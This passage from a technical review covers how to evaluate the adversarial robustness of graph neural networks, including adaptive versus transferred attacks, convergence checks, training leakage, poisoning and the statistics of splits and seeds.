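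Researchers could test whether size also affects the model by generating graphs of several sizes with the same procedure, as Gosch and colleagues did at a single size. They would keep mean degree, homophily, features, the number of classes and the number of labelled nodes the same, and repeat the attack at each size with increasing computation. If the large graphs look more robust at first but the gap closes as computation increases, the attack was too weak. A gap that remains after several different attacks would be better evidence that size affects robustness.

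Attacks give only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. Proving that the larger graph is more robust therefore requires a certificate that guarantees higher accuracy on it than some attack leaves on the small graph. Geisler and colleagues suspect that even an efficient certification method based on randomly altered copies of the graph is too slow at this scale, because it has to run the model so many times.

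### How to show that an attack has converged

One check is to give the attack more computation and see whether accuracy still falls. This can reveal an unfinished search, but the attack may have missed the worst case even if accuracy stops falling. On PubMed, Akhondzadeh and colleagues increased PR-BCD's block from 500 to 4 million pairs, and also its number of steps, without a noticeable improvement. PR-BCD seemed to have converged, yet with a budget of 10% it left a GCN with an accuracy of 55.5%, while EvA lowered it to 42.9%. EvA also kept improving with a larger population and more rounds, so the worst-case accuracy may be well below 42.9%.

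PR-BCD can get stuck because a gradient describes the effect of one very small change at a time. Flipping two edges together can hurt the attack even if flipping either one alone would help it. In targeted attacks on Cora ML, PR-BCD did better than EvA with a single change, but EvA did better with two or more. With up to ten changes, PR-BCD failed on 16 nodes and EvA on two.

EvA also uses more of a global budget than the other attack does on nodes with many edges and on nodes that the model classifies confidently. Attacking the easiest nodes first is optimal if each change affects only one target, as Geisler and colleagues assume in their analysis of losses. EvA's better results suggest that this assumption weakens an attack when neighbourhoods overlap.

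Several checks together give stronger evidence of convergence than a flat curve:

- Double the number of steps, then the block or population size, and report the accuracy each time. The changes should be small compared with the differences between random seeds.
- Start the run at each budget from the best result at the next smaller one. Accuracy should never rise with the budget, and a curve that barely falls suggests an unfinished search.
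- Start one attack from another's solution. If EvA quickly improves on the edges that PR-BCD chose, PR-BCD had not found the worst case.
- Compare the attack with a full search on a small graph. On Cora ML with a 10% budget, PR-BCD left a GCN with 64.5% accuracy and PGD, which considers every pair, left 66.2%. Random blocks therefore cost nothing there.
- For PGD and PR-BCD, report accuracy both before and after turning fractional edges into real ones. A large gap means that the attack found damage it could not carry out.
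- Attack the nodes in groups and all together, with the same total computation. On ogbn-arxiv, this check would have exposed the 63.51% as far too high.

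## How do the attacker's knowledge and the training setup change the ranking?

Even a thorough search for attacks can rank defences wrongly if it targets a different model from the one being tested. Many papers compute an attack on an undefended GCN and test every defence on the same altered graph. Defences that do well in such a test are often no better than the GCN against attacks designed for them. A model can also look robust because its training graph included the test nodes before the attack, and retraining on the attacked graph can reverse the order of two defences.

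### Why a transfer attack flatters a defence

A defence can beat a plain GCN when the attacker doesn't know about it, but do no better when the attacker does. Suppose a GCN favours a target's true class by a lead of 1.4, and four possible forged edges would lower that lead by 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The defence runs the same GCN but first deletes edges between nodes that share no features, including the first two forged edges. An attacker who can add two edges and knows only about the GCN picks those two. They lower the lead by 1.9 and flip the GCN's prediction, but the defence deletes them and still predicts the right class. An attacker who also knows about the filter picks the other two, which lower the lead by 1.5 and flip both models' predictions.

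More generally, let $a_f^*$ be the lowest accuracy that any allowed attack can cause in model $f$, and let $g_f$ be the amount by which the accuracy after a given attack exceeds it. If an attack on a surrogate $s$ also serves to test a defence $f$, the measured advantage of the defence is

$$(a_f^* - a_s^*) + (g_f - g_s)$$

The first bracket is the defence's real advantage. The second is usually positive because the attacker optimised the changes for the surrogate $s$, not for the defence $f$. If the strongest attack on each model would reduce its accuracy to 50%, but this attack leaves the surrogate at 52% and the defence at 70%, the defence appears 18 points better without being any more robust.

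The same bias can affect comparisons between undefended models. Ngo and colleagues use a GCN as the surrogate for five of their seven attacks and a simplified GCN for a sixth. PR-BCD does very well when the victim is also a GCN, but it no longer beats the simpler FGA against the other three undefended models. GraphSAGE may therefore rank as the most robust of the four partly because it differs from the surrogate.

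### Seven defences under adaptive attack

Mujkanovic and colleagues measured the size of this effect. Before running any experiments, they chose seven defences, usually the most cited of each type: GCN-Jaccard, SVD-GCN, Pro-GNN, GNNGuard, GRAND, Soft Median and RobustGCN, which describes each node by a probability distribution instead of fixed values. They tested each defence on five random splits of Cora ML and Citeseer, using global and targeted attacks made both before and after training. For comparison, they transferred attacks from a GCN with standard settings.

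Adaptive attacks lowered the measured robustness (the area under the accuracy curve) by 40% on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. SVD-GCN did worst. Changing 2% of the edges of Cora ML, or about 100 edges, brought its accuracy below 24%.

Almost half of the defences did worse than a well-tuned, undefended GCN, and most of the others did about as well. GRAND and Soft Median kept an advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than their designers had reported. Even this comparison may overstate how well the defences did relative to the GCN. Many researchers have worked on attacks against GCNs, so the estimate for the GCN is probably closer to its true worst case than the estimates for the defences are.

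The results also varied between two very similar graphs. GRAND was a good choice on Citeseer but did less well on Cora ML, where targeted attacks were also harder to defend against. Most designers had developed their defences on these two graphs. Mujkanovic and colleagues ask whether robustness is even worse on other graphs, but do not answer the question.

The changes that worked differed between defences. Against GNNGuard, the attacks linked nodes with very similar features, because its filter lets such links through, and deleted more edges than usual. Against SVD-GCN, they linked nodes that already had many edges. GCN-Jaccard's filter blocked links between papers with no words in common, but papers on different topics often share a word, so the attacks could still link nodes of different classes about as often as they did on the plain GCN.

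Knowing how a defence works helped the attacker more than knowing its parameters. Giving Nettack the defended model's own weights rarely made it stronger, but making it avoid edges that the defence would filter out often made it much stronger. Developing a first working attack took about half an hour for GCN-Jaccard and three days for SVD-GCN. Attacks on other defences needed more experimentation.

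One useful check is a greedy attack that needs no gradients. It tries every possible change to the edges of the target and its neighbours on the defended model itself, keeps the most damaging one, and repeats. The number of model runs grows with the budget, the number of nodes and the target's degree. With a budget equal to the target's degree, the attack takes roughly 40,000 runs for an average node in Cora ML, 890,000 for an average blog in Polblogs and 33 million for an average paper in ogbn-arxiv. Polblogs needs far more runs than Cora ML, despite having fewer nodes, because its nodes have more edges on average.

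### The case for an attacker who does not know the defence

Ngo and colleagues instead argue that, in practice, attackers do not know which model or defence they face, and defenders do not know which attack to expect, so their benchmark leaves out crafted attacks. In this setting, GNNGuard is the best defence on the homophilous graphs. With one change per target after training, attacks flip 5.0% of its predictions on average, compared with 18% to 27% for the other eight defences.

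GNNGuard did not keep a clear advantage over the GCN under the adaptive attacks of Mujkanovic and colleagues. ElasticGNN, which limits how strongly very different neighbours can influence each other, shows the opposite pattern. It ranks sixth of nine in the same transfer test, with a rate of 22.0%, but Hou and colleagues found that it was one of three models that clearly beat a GCN under adaptive targeted attacks on Cora ML and Citeseer. The experiments also differ in budgets and targets, so the attacker's knowledge may not explain the whole reversal.

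Ngo and colleagues ran one adaptive test, optimising PR-BCD directly on ElasticGNN and RobustGCN. They compared it with PR-BCD transferred from a GCN and called the differences marginal. In evasion attacks on the three citation graphs, the transferred version did more damage in 15 of 30 comparisons and the adaptive version in 12, with three ties. The largest differences were for RobustGCN on Cora. The table shows the percentage of targets misclassified in that case.

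| Changes per target | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive PR-BCD | 27.7 | 49.3 | 56.1 | 60.5 | 62.9 |
| Transferred PR-BCD | 32.4 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 64.7 | 64.9 |

An attacker who knows the defence can always use the transferred changes, so the best adaptive attack is at least as strong as the transferred one. If the adaptive attack does worse, its search has failed to find changes that are known to exist, so these numbers do not show that knowing the defence is useless. The search may fail because RobustGCN draws random values when it makes a prediction, which can make gradients noisy.

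The labels leave some doubt because the table's caption calls the "NA" version adaptive, while "NA" means non-adaptive in the rest of the paper. If the caption were right, knowing the defence would give the attacker an advantage of up to nine points here. The difference is more than marginal whichever meaning is correct.

The test also leaves out GNNGuard, the defence whose ranking depends most on the answer. Its first place therefore comes entirely from tests against attackers who do not know that it filters edges.

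Ngo and colleagues estimate how well a defence would withstand an attacker who has standard tools but has not studied it, while Mujkanovic and colleagues estimate how much damage any attacker could do within the budget. The first estimate matters to an operator who can keep the defence secret, and Mujkanovic and colleagues agree that transfer attacks are relevant to security because real attackers rarely know everything.

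The main question is how long such secrecy lasts. Many of these defences have public code, and an attacker can try several without knowing which one is in use. Graph changes computed to attack Pro-GNN, for example, also worked well against many other models. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore published their attacked graphs as a minimum test for new defences. A defence that fails on any of them is not robust, but passing is only weak evidence of robustness. SVD-GCN would have passed part of the test if the collection had not included the attacks designed for it. On Cora ML, the global attack designed for a model was the most damaging one in 15 of 16 cases.

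The adaptive result is the relevant evidence for a claim that one architecture is more robust than another. A transfer result supports only the narrower claim that a defence resists a particular set of attacks.

### Adaptive tests on other graphs

There is little evidence from adaptive attacks outside the small citation graphs. Mujkanovic and colleagues tested one on ogbn-arxiv, using cosine similarity to adapt GCN-Jaccard's filter to continuous features. The filter gave some protection against a transferred attack, but under an adaptive PR-BCD attack the model did slightly worse than the plain GCN. This is in the same direction as the results on small graphs, but they used a single random seed and a block of one million node pairs, about 0.007% of all pairs, so a more thorough search could change the results.

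Wang and colleagues report testing RGDM against an adaptive version of Metattack on four graphs, including Polblogs, and conclude that adding RGDM to SG-GSR brings modest but consistent gains. The strength of this evidence depends on how well the attack handles RGDM's edge selection. Yes-or-no decisions about edges can leave a gradient attack with little useful information, so the attack may do little damage because its search failed rather than because the defence is strong, as probably happened with PR-BCD on RobustGCN.

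RGDM also keeps all the attacked edges in the graph. On Citeseer, 785 synthetic edges lower the attacker's share of the total from 25% to 20.6%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the larger denominator. A simple check would be to design an attack for SG-GSR alone and apply it to the combined model. If it did more damage than the adaptive attack on RGDM, the adaptive attack would be too weak to be good evidence of a gain of one or two points.

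Hou and colleagues designed RUNG with adaptive attacks in mind. In their first experiment, even the three best existing models fell below an MLP as the budget grew. They traced this to the way the models combine neighbours. If $y$ is the difference between the descriptions of two linked nodes, a layer like the GCN's pulls them together with a strength proportional to $y$, so very different neighbours have the most influence. The three better models use a roughly constant pull, which limits the effect of each forged edge but lets many of them add up. In RUNG, the pull is proportional to

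$$\max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{y}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is a threshold. With $\gamma = 2$, a neighbour at a distance of 1 pulls with half strength and one at a distance of 3 has no effect. An attacker who knows the rule must choose partners that already resemble the target, and these have less power to move it. GNNGuard also cuts edges between unlike nodes, but only below a cosine similarity of 0.1, which leaves an attacker many more partners.

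Hou and colleagues report that RUNG is much more robust than earlier defences and stays accurate on clean graphs. But their targeted comparison covers only Cora ML and Citeseer, so it does not test the rule on a heterophilous graph or on one without features.

### Test nodes in the training graph

In the transductive setting, the model trains on the whole graph with only the test labels hidden. This suits the task of filling in missing labels on a fixed graph, but it causes a problem for evasion attacks, because the model has already trained on the clean version of everything the attacker will change.

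Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, show that perfect robustness is then trivial. Take any trained model $f$ and store the clean graph $G$ with it. Whenever somebody presents an attacked graph $G'$, ignore it and classify the stored one:

$$\tilde f(G') = f(G)$$

The new model $\tilde f$ has the same clean accuracy as $f$, and no attack can lower it. The attacker may leave the graph unchanged, so a model's error under attack is never below its clean error. Therefore, if $f$ has the lowest possible clean error, $\tilde f$ also has the lowest possible error under attack.

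Trained models can also retain information about the clean graph, though nobody would propose this as a defence. Gosch and colleagues studied adversarial training, which attacks the model at every training step so that it learns to resist. Earlier work often combined it with self-training, where a first model predicts labels for the unlabelled nodes and a second model learns from both these predictions and the real labels. The first model makes its predictions from the clean graph, including for the test nodes, so the predicted labels carry information about that graph into the second model.

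To separate the two effects, Gosch and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora in four ways: normally, with adversarial training, with self-training, and with both. The adversarial training used PGD with a budget of 10% of the edges. Most of the gain in robustness came from self-training. Adding adversarial training helped only slightly, and adversarial training alone could make the model less robust. They found the same pattern with other architectures, datasets and attack strengths.

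They then used the same combined training, with a budget of 100% of the edges, on GPR-GNN, which can learn how much to rely on the edges. Its accuracy stayed almost constant under severe attacks, while the accuracy of a GCN trained the same way fell quickly. GPR-GNN had learned to behave like an MLP and to reproduce the predicted label for each set of features it had seen.

Polblogs would make this kind of memorising especially easy. The first layer has a separate row of weights for each blog, so self-training could store the blog's predicted label there, and the model could then classify all the blogs without using any edges. It would appear extremely robust in an evasion test, even though it had learned nothing that applies to a new blog.

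The inductive alternative removes the validation and test nodes, along with their edges, before training and puts them back for the test. Memorising the training graph then doesn't help, because it doesn't contain the new nodes' clean edges. The Graph Robustness Benchmark described earlier also keeps test nodes out of training. Gosch and colleagues still found that adversarial training helped in the inductive setting. On Cora ML, a GPR-GNN lost about a quarter as much accuracy under attack with adversarial training as with standard training.

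An inductive test needs a split that leaves enough edges between training nodes. Ngo and colleagues use 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. Keeping only the training nodes would leave about 1% of the edges, or about 53 of Cora's 5,278. If validation and test nodes together made up 20% of the graph, about 64% of the edges would remain. Polblogs cannot be tested inductively with the usual placeholder features, because a new blog would have no trained row of weights. The test would require features that new blogs also have, such as text.

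Transductive evasion results are still useful when a defence fails, because it failed despite having seen the clean graph. Most defences did so in the tests by Mujkanovic and colleagues. Success is harder to interpret, especially for methods that learn from unlabelled nodes, such as GRAND. If Pro-GNN were attacked and kept using the adjacency matrix it had learned from the clean graph, it would come close to memorising that graph, as in the proof.

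### Evasion and poisoning can reverse a ranking

Ngo and colleagues use the same edge changes for evasion and poisoning, so their results show what retraining adds. The table shows the percentage of targets misclassified with one edge change per target, first for evasion and then for poisoning. The figures are averages over seven attacks, except on ogbn-arxiv, where only three ran.

| Graph | GCN | GRAND | RUNG | GARNET |
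|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 26.7 → 29.4 | 16.3 → 20.8 | 18.6 → 18.8 | 18.9 → 20.5 |
| Citeseer | 25.4 → 29.9 | 20.5 → 23.5 | 18.6 → 19.0 | 20.0 → 21.5 |
| PubMed | 30.6 → 30.3 | 20.4 → 20.6 | OOR | 16.0 → 16.5 |
| Chameleon | 36.9 → 43.8 | 2.3 → 4.8 | 1.3 → 12.3 | 13.7 → 26.1 |
| Squirrel | 38.9 → 41.6 | 4.4 → 9.5 | 1.7 → 13.6 | 13.0 → 21.9 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 25.3 → 25.3 | – | – | – |

For the GCN, retraining adds 3 to 7 points on Cora, Citeseer, Chameleon and Squirrel but makes almost no difference on PubMed and ogbn-arxiv. Nettack's average rate across all four undefended models also rises with retraining on Cora (from 26.7% to 32.6%) and Citeseer (from 26.1% to 34.8%), but falls slightly on PubMed (from 31.0% to 30.1%). PubMed is therefore more vulnerable to Nettack than Citeseer in evasion but less vulnerable in poisoning.

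The order of the defences also changes between evasion and poisoning. On Cora, GRAND is the best of the three in evasion and the worst in poisoning, though the differences are only a few points. On Chameleon and Squirrel, RUNG beats GRAND in evasion, but GRAND has the lower rate in poisoning, by 7.5 points on Chameleon and 4.1 on Squirrel.

Ngo and colleagues write that defences generally cope better with poisoning than with evasion, citing a lower average rate for Nettack under poisoning. But with one change per target, the average rate over all attacks is higher under poisoning in 22 of the 25 available combinations of a defence and a citation graph.

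Some of this increase may come from retraining itself, because a retrained model can get some low-margin targets wrong even if the edge changes do no harm. RUNG's results under Nettack on Squirrel suggest that this happens. A damaging attack should do more harm with more changes, but RUNG's poisoning rate stays between 6.5% and 6.9% whether the attacker makes one change or five. The same changes flip at most 1.6% of its targets without retraining. Retraining on the clean graph and counting the errors on the same targets would show how much of the poisoning rate comes from retraining alone.

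Poisoning can also do more damage than these results show, because the attacks do not take retraining into account. For global attacks, Mujkanovic and colleagues found that computing gradients through the training process almost always did more damage than reusing changes from an evasion attack. However, Metattack did less damage than the reused changes when it simulated training with the Adam optimiser, but not when it used plain gradient descent.

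Averaging over evasion and poisoning would hide these differences. On Chameleon, the average rate is 3.5% for GRAND and 6.8% for RUNG, which makes RUNG look almost twice as vulnerable even though its rate is lower under evasion. Some averages in Ngo and colleagues' appendix combine the two settings, including the 20.33% rate for GRAND on the citation graphs. Operators need the evasion result if they train a model once on trusted data, and the poisoning result if they regularly retrain it on links that outsiders can add.

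### Which attack settings to report

A paper should state what the attacker knows about the graph, the labels, the model's parameters and the defence. Calling an attack "white-box" is not enough, because an attacker can have all the parameters and still use a method that wastes its budget on edges the defence deletes. For a transfer attack, the paper should also report the surrogate's architecture and settings. For an adaptive attack, it should report which parts of the defence the attacker took into account or replaced to obtain gradients. The final test should use the complete defence.

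Researchers should report transferred and adaptive results in separate columns and use the more damaging of the two as the estimate of robustness. They should attack the undefended baseline just as thoroughly. If the adaptive attack does less damage than the transferred one, they should report this as a fault in the adaptive attack.

Papers reporting evasion results should state whether the test nodes and their edges were present during training, and whether the method used predicted labels or any other information from those nodes. Papers reporting poisoning results should state whether the attacker planned for retraining or reused changes from an evasion attack, and give the error rate after retraining with an attack budget of zero.

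## How many splits, seeds and tuning runs does a comparison need?

The number needed depends on how small a difference the comparison has to detect and on whether the models share splits, targets and attacked graphs. Five splits with three runs on each are typically enough to distinguish two models whose misclassification rates differ by about 10 percentage points. To distinguish models that differ by one or two points, researchers usually have to compare them run by run.

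### Where the variation comes from

Two runs of the same experiment can give different results for several reasons:

- The split divides the nodes into training, validation and test sets, so it determines which labels the model learns from and which nodes it has to classify.
- The seed, a number that fixes a program's random choices, determines the model's initial weights and any random steps in training.
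- A targeted attack covers only a sample of nodes, and another sample may be easier or harder to attack.
- The attack makes random choices of its own, such as PR-BCD's blocks of candidate edges, and its surrogate has its own initial weights.
- Tuning can pick different settings on each split.
- Graphics cards may add numbers in a different order each time, and training can magnify the tiny rounding differences.

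A "±" after an average covers only what the researchers varied between runs. In their main results, Ngo and colleagues varied the split, the seed and the targets. Their "±" does not include variation from hardware or, on ogbn-arxiv, from the split, because they used only one split there.

In their table of average rates for each defence, however, the ± figures match the spread across the seven attacks. RUNG's rate of 1.65 ± 0.74 on Squirrel therefore shows that the attacks did about equally badly, not that the 15 runs agreed.

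### One protocol, step by step

On every graph except ogbn-arxiv, Ngo and colleagues do the following:

1. Draw five random splits with the 10/10/80 division into training, validation and test nodes. All models use the same five splits.
2. On each split, train the model with every combination of settings on its list, and keep the combination that does best on the clean validation nodes. Tune the surrogates in the same way.
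3. Train the model with the chosen settings, stopping when the validation results no longer improve.
4. Choose 50 test nodes that this model classifies correctly, using the mix of degrees and margins described earlier.
5. Attack each target separately. Check whether the trained model now gets it wrong (evasion), then retrain on the changed graph and check again (poisoning).
6. Do steps 3 to 5 three times on each split, and average the results.

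Each rate therefore covers 5 × 3 × 50 = 750 attacks. On ogbn-arxiv, the dataset's official split and three runs give 150.

The published pseudocode differs from the text in two places. It counts an attack as successful when the prediction is still correct, and it passes the test nodes to the training routine during tuning. Anyone who reimplements the protocol should follow the text, where an attack succeeds if the prediction is wrong and tuning uses only training and validation nodes.

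Ngo and colleagues report a total of 453,461 experiments. This is somewhat too high, because it adds the 14,151 combinations of settings to the runs that tested them and includes 6,750 runs that their table excludes from the actual count. Correcting these errors and the miscounted failures mentioned earlier leaves about 430,500 experiments, of which 79% are tuning runs. But the total omits most of the retraining for poisoning, which takes 750 models for each rate, not 15.

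### How precise is a misclassification rate?

If $n$ attacks were independent and each succeeded with probability $p$, the standard error of the measured rate would be

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a rate of 40%, the standard error is 1.8 points with 750 attacks and 4.0 points with 150. A measured rate usually lies within two standard errors of the true one, so if 40% of the 150 attacks on ogbn-arxiv succeed, the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 48%. Against the GCN on that graph, with five changes per target, PR-BCD leads the naive baseline L1D-RND by four targets out of 150, which is too small a difference to rank the two attacks.

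The attacks are not fully independent, though. The 50 targets in a run share one trained model, and if that model is fragile, all of them are easier to flip. The three runs on a split also share training nodes and settings. Some targets recur as well, because each high-degree node has an 80% chance of being in the test set, where the selection is likely to pick it again.

In an extreme case, the results of L1D-RND against the GCN on Squirrel have a standard deviation of 33 points across 15 runs. If the targets were independent, it would be only about 6 points, so the runs differ for some other reason. The standard error of the average is 8.5 points if all 15 runs are independent, and 14.8 points if the variation is entirely between the five splits.

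On ogbn-arxiv, the deviation can instead be suspiciously small. SGA with five changes flips 58.67% ± 1.15% of the GCN's targets, although independent samples of 50 targets would give a standard deviation of about 7 points. These figures match three runs that flipped 29, 29 and 30 targets. The runs probably attacked many of the same nodes, so their agreement is weak evidence of what would happen on another split.

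Some of the printed deviations are also in a different unit. For L1D-RND on Cora, the main results list 13.20 ± 0.04 for the GCN and 6.27 ± 4.13 for GNNGuard. An appendix table lists the same GCN result as 13.20 ± 4.33, so the 0.04 is evidently a fraction, while the other figures are in percentage points. A reader who took the 0.04 as percentage points would think the GCN's results varied about a hundred times less than GNNGuard's.

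### Why one split is not enough

Early GNN papers often reused the same fixed split of each dataset. *Pitfalls of Graph Neural Network Evaluation* (Shchur, Mumme and colleagues, 2018) compared four prominent models and found that changing the split dramatically changed their ranking. It also found that simpler models could beat more sophisticated ones when all were tuned equally carefully.

A result can hold up on new splits. *Variational Inference for Graph Convolutional Networks in the Absence of Graph Data* (2019) repeated its attack study with random splits instead of fixed ones. Accuracy dropped slightly for every method, but the paper's own method, VGCN, still did best overall, especially when the attack added many false edges. A rival, EGCN, had a small advantage when the attack removed 1,000 or 2,000 edges, but its results varied considerably more than they had on the fixed splits.

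### What tuning changes

Ngo and colleagues also ran their attacks on models with fixed settings, which shows how much tuning matters. The next table gives how much SGA's poisoning rate changed with tuning, in percentage points, averaged over budgets of one to five changes. A positive number means the tuned model is more vulnerable. GIN is an undefended model that usually sums the neighbours' descriptions without averaging them.

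| Victim | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | +2.5 | +3.3 | +1.8 |
| GIN | +15.5 | +15.0 | +6.3 |
| GraphSAGE | +11.6 | +9.3 | −5.9 |
| PNA | +6.2 | +10.5 | −0.8 |

The effect of tuning on GIN averages 15.27 points over Cora and Citeseer. Tuning makes GraphSAGE more vulnerable on these two graphs but less vulnerable on PubMed, which shifts the gap between Cora and PubMed by 17.5 points. Researchers who skip tuning could easily mistake a shift of this size for an effect of the graphs.

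Tuning changed the success rate by an average of 5.19 points in absolute terms across all attacks and undefended models. Some of this change may come from the surrogates, which Ngo and colleagues also tuned. L1D-RND, the naive baseline, has no surrogate, so its results depend only on the victim. Tuning lowered its success rate against GIN and GraphSAGE by 9.15 points on average. Without tuning, it would have looked much stronger compared with the other attacks.

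Tuning also adds noise. Cora's validation set has about 271 nodes, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 2.4 points. The GCN has 2,187 combinations of settings, and many probably score within that margin of the best. All combinations share the same validation nodes, which removes some of the noise in comparing them, but the choice among near-ties is still partly luck. Two combinations with almost the same clean accuracy may differ in robustness.

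Unequal tuning can bias a comparison even with many splits. GRAND has 4,374 hyperparameter combinations, while GNNGuard has only 48 and GCN-Jaccard has six. If the combinations tried for a defence leave out its best settings, averaging over more runs will not correct the result.

Tuning on clean validation data can also favour settings that weaken a defence. A filter that deletes very few edges may score best on a clean graph because it keeps the genuine ones. In a real poisoning attack, the operator has only the attacked graph to tune on. A poisoning study could therefore report two sets of results, one tuned on the clean graph and one tuned on the attacked graph.

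### Initial weights and training length

The way a model's initial weights are drawn can affect its robustness even when clean accuracy hardly changes. Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2024), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, derived upper bounds on how far an attack can move a GCN's outputs. For attacks on features, the bound is proportional to

$$\epsilon\prod_{i=1}^{T}\left(2^t\,\|W_0^{(i)}\| + 2^{t+1}\,\|W_*^{(i)}\|\right)$$

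where $\epsilon$ is the budget, $T$ the number of layers and $t$ the number of passes over the training data. $W_0^{(i)}$ contains the initial weights of layer $i$, and $W_*^{(i)}$ the weights towards which training converges. The bound for attacks on edges contains the same product and a further term with its square. Both bounds grow with larger initial weights and longer training.

A larger upper bound does not prove that a model is more vulnerable, and this one is extremely loose. After the 300 passes used in the experiments, $2^t$ is about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Ennadir and colleagues note that $(1+\eta L)^t$ can replace $2^t$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $L$ limits how quickly the gradient can change. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $L = 1$, this factor is about 20 after 300 passes.

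The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theory. Ennadir and colleagues trained two-layer GCNs on Cora and Citeseer, starting from random weights with different spreads, then attacked them with PGD and Metattack at budgets of 10% to 40% of the edges. The attacks were more successful when the spread was wider, with gaps of 5 to 15 points at some of the larger budgets. The abstract mentions gaps of up to 50%, but the largest gap in the text, about 60 points, is for an ordinary neural network that classifies handwritten digits.

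Training length mattered too. As training went on, clean accuracy rose and then levelled off, while accuracy under attack peaked and then fell. The stopping rule can therefore change a robustness result, even if it makes little difference on clean data.

These experiments vary the method of drawing the initial weights, not the seed, so the gaps are not ordinary variation between runs. The method is another setting to tune. Ngo and colleagues instead kept each model's usual method, which differs between the GCN, GraphSAGE and GCORN, so part of the difference between these models could come from their initial weights.

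The size of the effect also depends on the graph. When Ennadir and colleagues repeated the experiment with RobustGCN and GCN-Jaccard, the gaps were small on Cora but clear on Citeseer and ACM. They averaged 10 runs on each dataset's public split and reported no error bars, partly because fixed splits reduce the effect of randomness. But a fixed split leaves out the variation between splits, so the results don't show whether the gaps would appear on other splits.

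### Attacks that depend on the seed

An attack sometimes works only because the attacker and the victim use the same seed. When Mujkanovic and colleagues computed graph changes on a trained Pro-GNN and reused them for poisoning, the changes were effective only if they retrained the model with the original seed. Testing with the same seed would overstate what a real attacker could do, but testing one such attack with new seeds could make Pro-GNN look robust.

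Their remedy was to train several models on the clean graph with different seeds and pick one at random for each step of PGD, so that the changes to the graph have to work on more than one set of weights. A poisoning study should therefore retrain the victim with seeds that were not used to compute the attack.

The number of attack attempts per target also affects the result. A random attack that flips a target in 30% of attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. An evasion attacker who can query the model can try all five and keep the best. Researchers who report the best attempt should use the same number of attempts for every model and should not mix these results with averages over single attempts.

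### Comparing models on the same runs

When two models are tested on the same attacked graphs, much of the variation between runs affects both and cancels out in the difference between their accuracies. The invented example below gives accuracies in percent for two models that share the split, attacked graph and training seed within each run.

| Run | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
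| 1 | 70.0 | 71.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 68.0 | 69.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 76.0 | 77.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 1.0 |
| Mean | 72.0 | 73.2 | 1.2 |
| Standard deviation | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.27 |

B wins every run by a similar margin, with an average gain of 1.2 points. The standard error of the paired difference is $0.27/\sqrt5 = 0.12$ points, so the gain is about ten times its standard error. If we treated the two columns as unrelated samples, the standard error would be 1.9 points and we couldn't rule out chance.

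Wang and colleagues used this method with 10 shared attack seeds to test whether RGDM improves SG-GSR. The table gives their results under Metattack with a budget of 25% of the edges. The last two columns give the gain divided by its standard error, first with the runs treated as unrelated and then as paired.

| Graph | SG-GSR | With RGDM | Paired gain | Ratio, unpaired | Ratio, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
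| Cora | 77.8 ± 1.3 | 79.1 ± 1.6 | 1.3 ± 0.3 | 2.0 | 13.7 |
| Citeseer | 72.7 ± 1.4 | 75.3 ± 1.0 | 2.6 ± 0.4 | 4.8 | 20.6 |
| Polblogs | 87.8 ± 1.1 | 88.8 ± 1.8 | 1.0 ± 0.3 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| PubMed | 87.2 ± 1.4 | 88.6 ± 1.3 | 1.4 ± 0.3 | 2.3 | 14.8 |

The usual threshold for statistical significance is a ratio of about 2. The ratio for the Polblogs gain is far above that with pairing, but would fall below it without pairing.

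However, the published figures are hard to reconcile. If two sets of paired results have standard deviations of 1.1 and 1.8, their differences must have a standard deviation of at least 0.7, so the 0.3 reported for Polblogs can't come from the runs in the accuracy columns. Wang and colleagues describe the paired evaluation as separate, but separate runs should give slightly different average gains from those in the accuracy tables, and on all four graphs the gains agree to the decimal. Publishing the 10 pairs for each graph would clear this up.

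Pairing makes a comparison more precise, but the comparison can still be unfair. If both models are tested on graph changes computed against an undefended GCN, the defence can have a misleading advantage, which a paired test can measure precisely. With adaptive attacks, the models can share the split, the targets and the budget, but each needs its own attack. Sharing a seed helps little if the models have different architectures, because the same seed then produces different weights.

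Ngo and colleagues use the same splits for every model but choose targets from the nodes that each model classifies correctly, so the targets can differ between models. For a paired comparison, researchers could use nodes that both models classify correctly and report how many there are. These nodes may be easier than average, so the ordinary rate is still useful.

### Using a limited number of runs

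Extra seeds can't replace extra splits. Suppose an experiment has $K$ splits, $R$ runs per split and $T$ targets per run. If the different sources of variation are independent, the standard error of the average is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{KR} + \frac{p(1-p)}{KRT}}$$

where $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation between splits and $\sigma_r$ the one between runs on a split. The next table assumes that these are 4 and 2 points and that the misclassification rate is 40%.

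| Splits | Runs per split | Targets per run | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 50 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 3 | 50 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 3 | 100 | 2.3 |
| 15 | 1 | 50 | 2.1 |

All four designs use 15 runs, but if you tune on every split, the last one needs three times as much tuning as the designs with five splits. Adding targets improves an evasion experiment with less compute because they need no further training, but in targeted poisoning each extra target requires retraining the model.

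A small pilot can show how many runs are necessary. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ at the usual 5% significance level, a paired comparison needs roughly

$$n = \frac{7.8\,s^2}{\delta^2}$$

pairs, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences. An unpaired comparison needs about $15.7\,\sigma^2/\delta^2$ runs of each model, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single model's results. For a difference of one point and $\sigma = 1.4$, that is 31 runs of each model. With pairing and $s = 0.4$, the formula gives only two pairs, but it is unreliable for such small numbers, and five pairs would be a sensible minimum.

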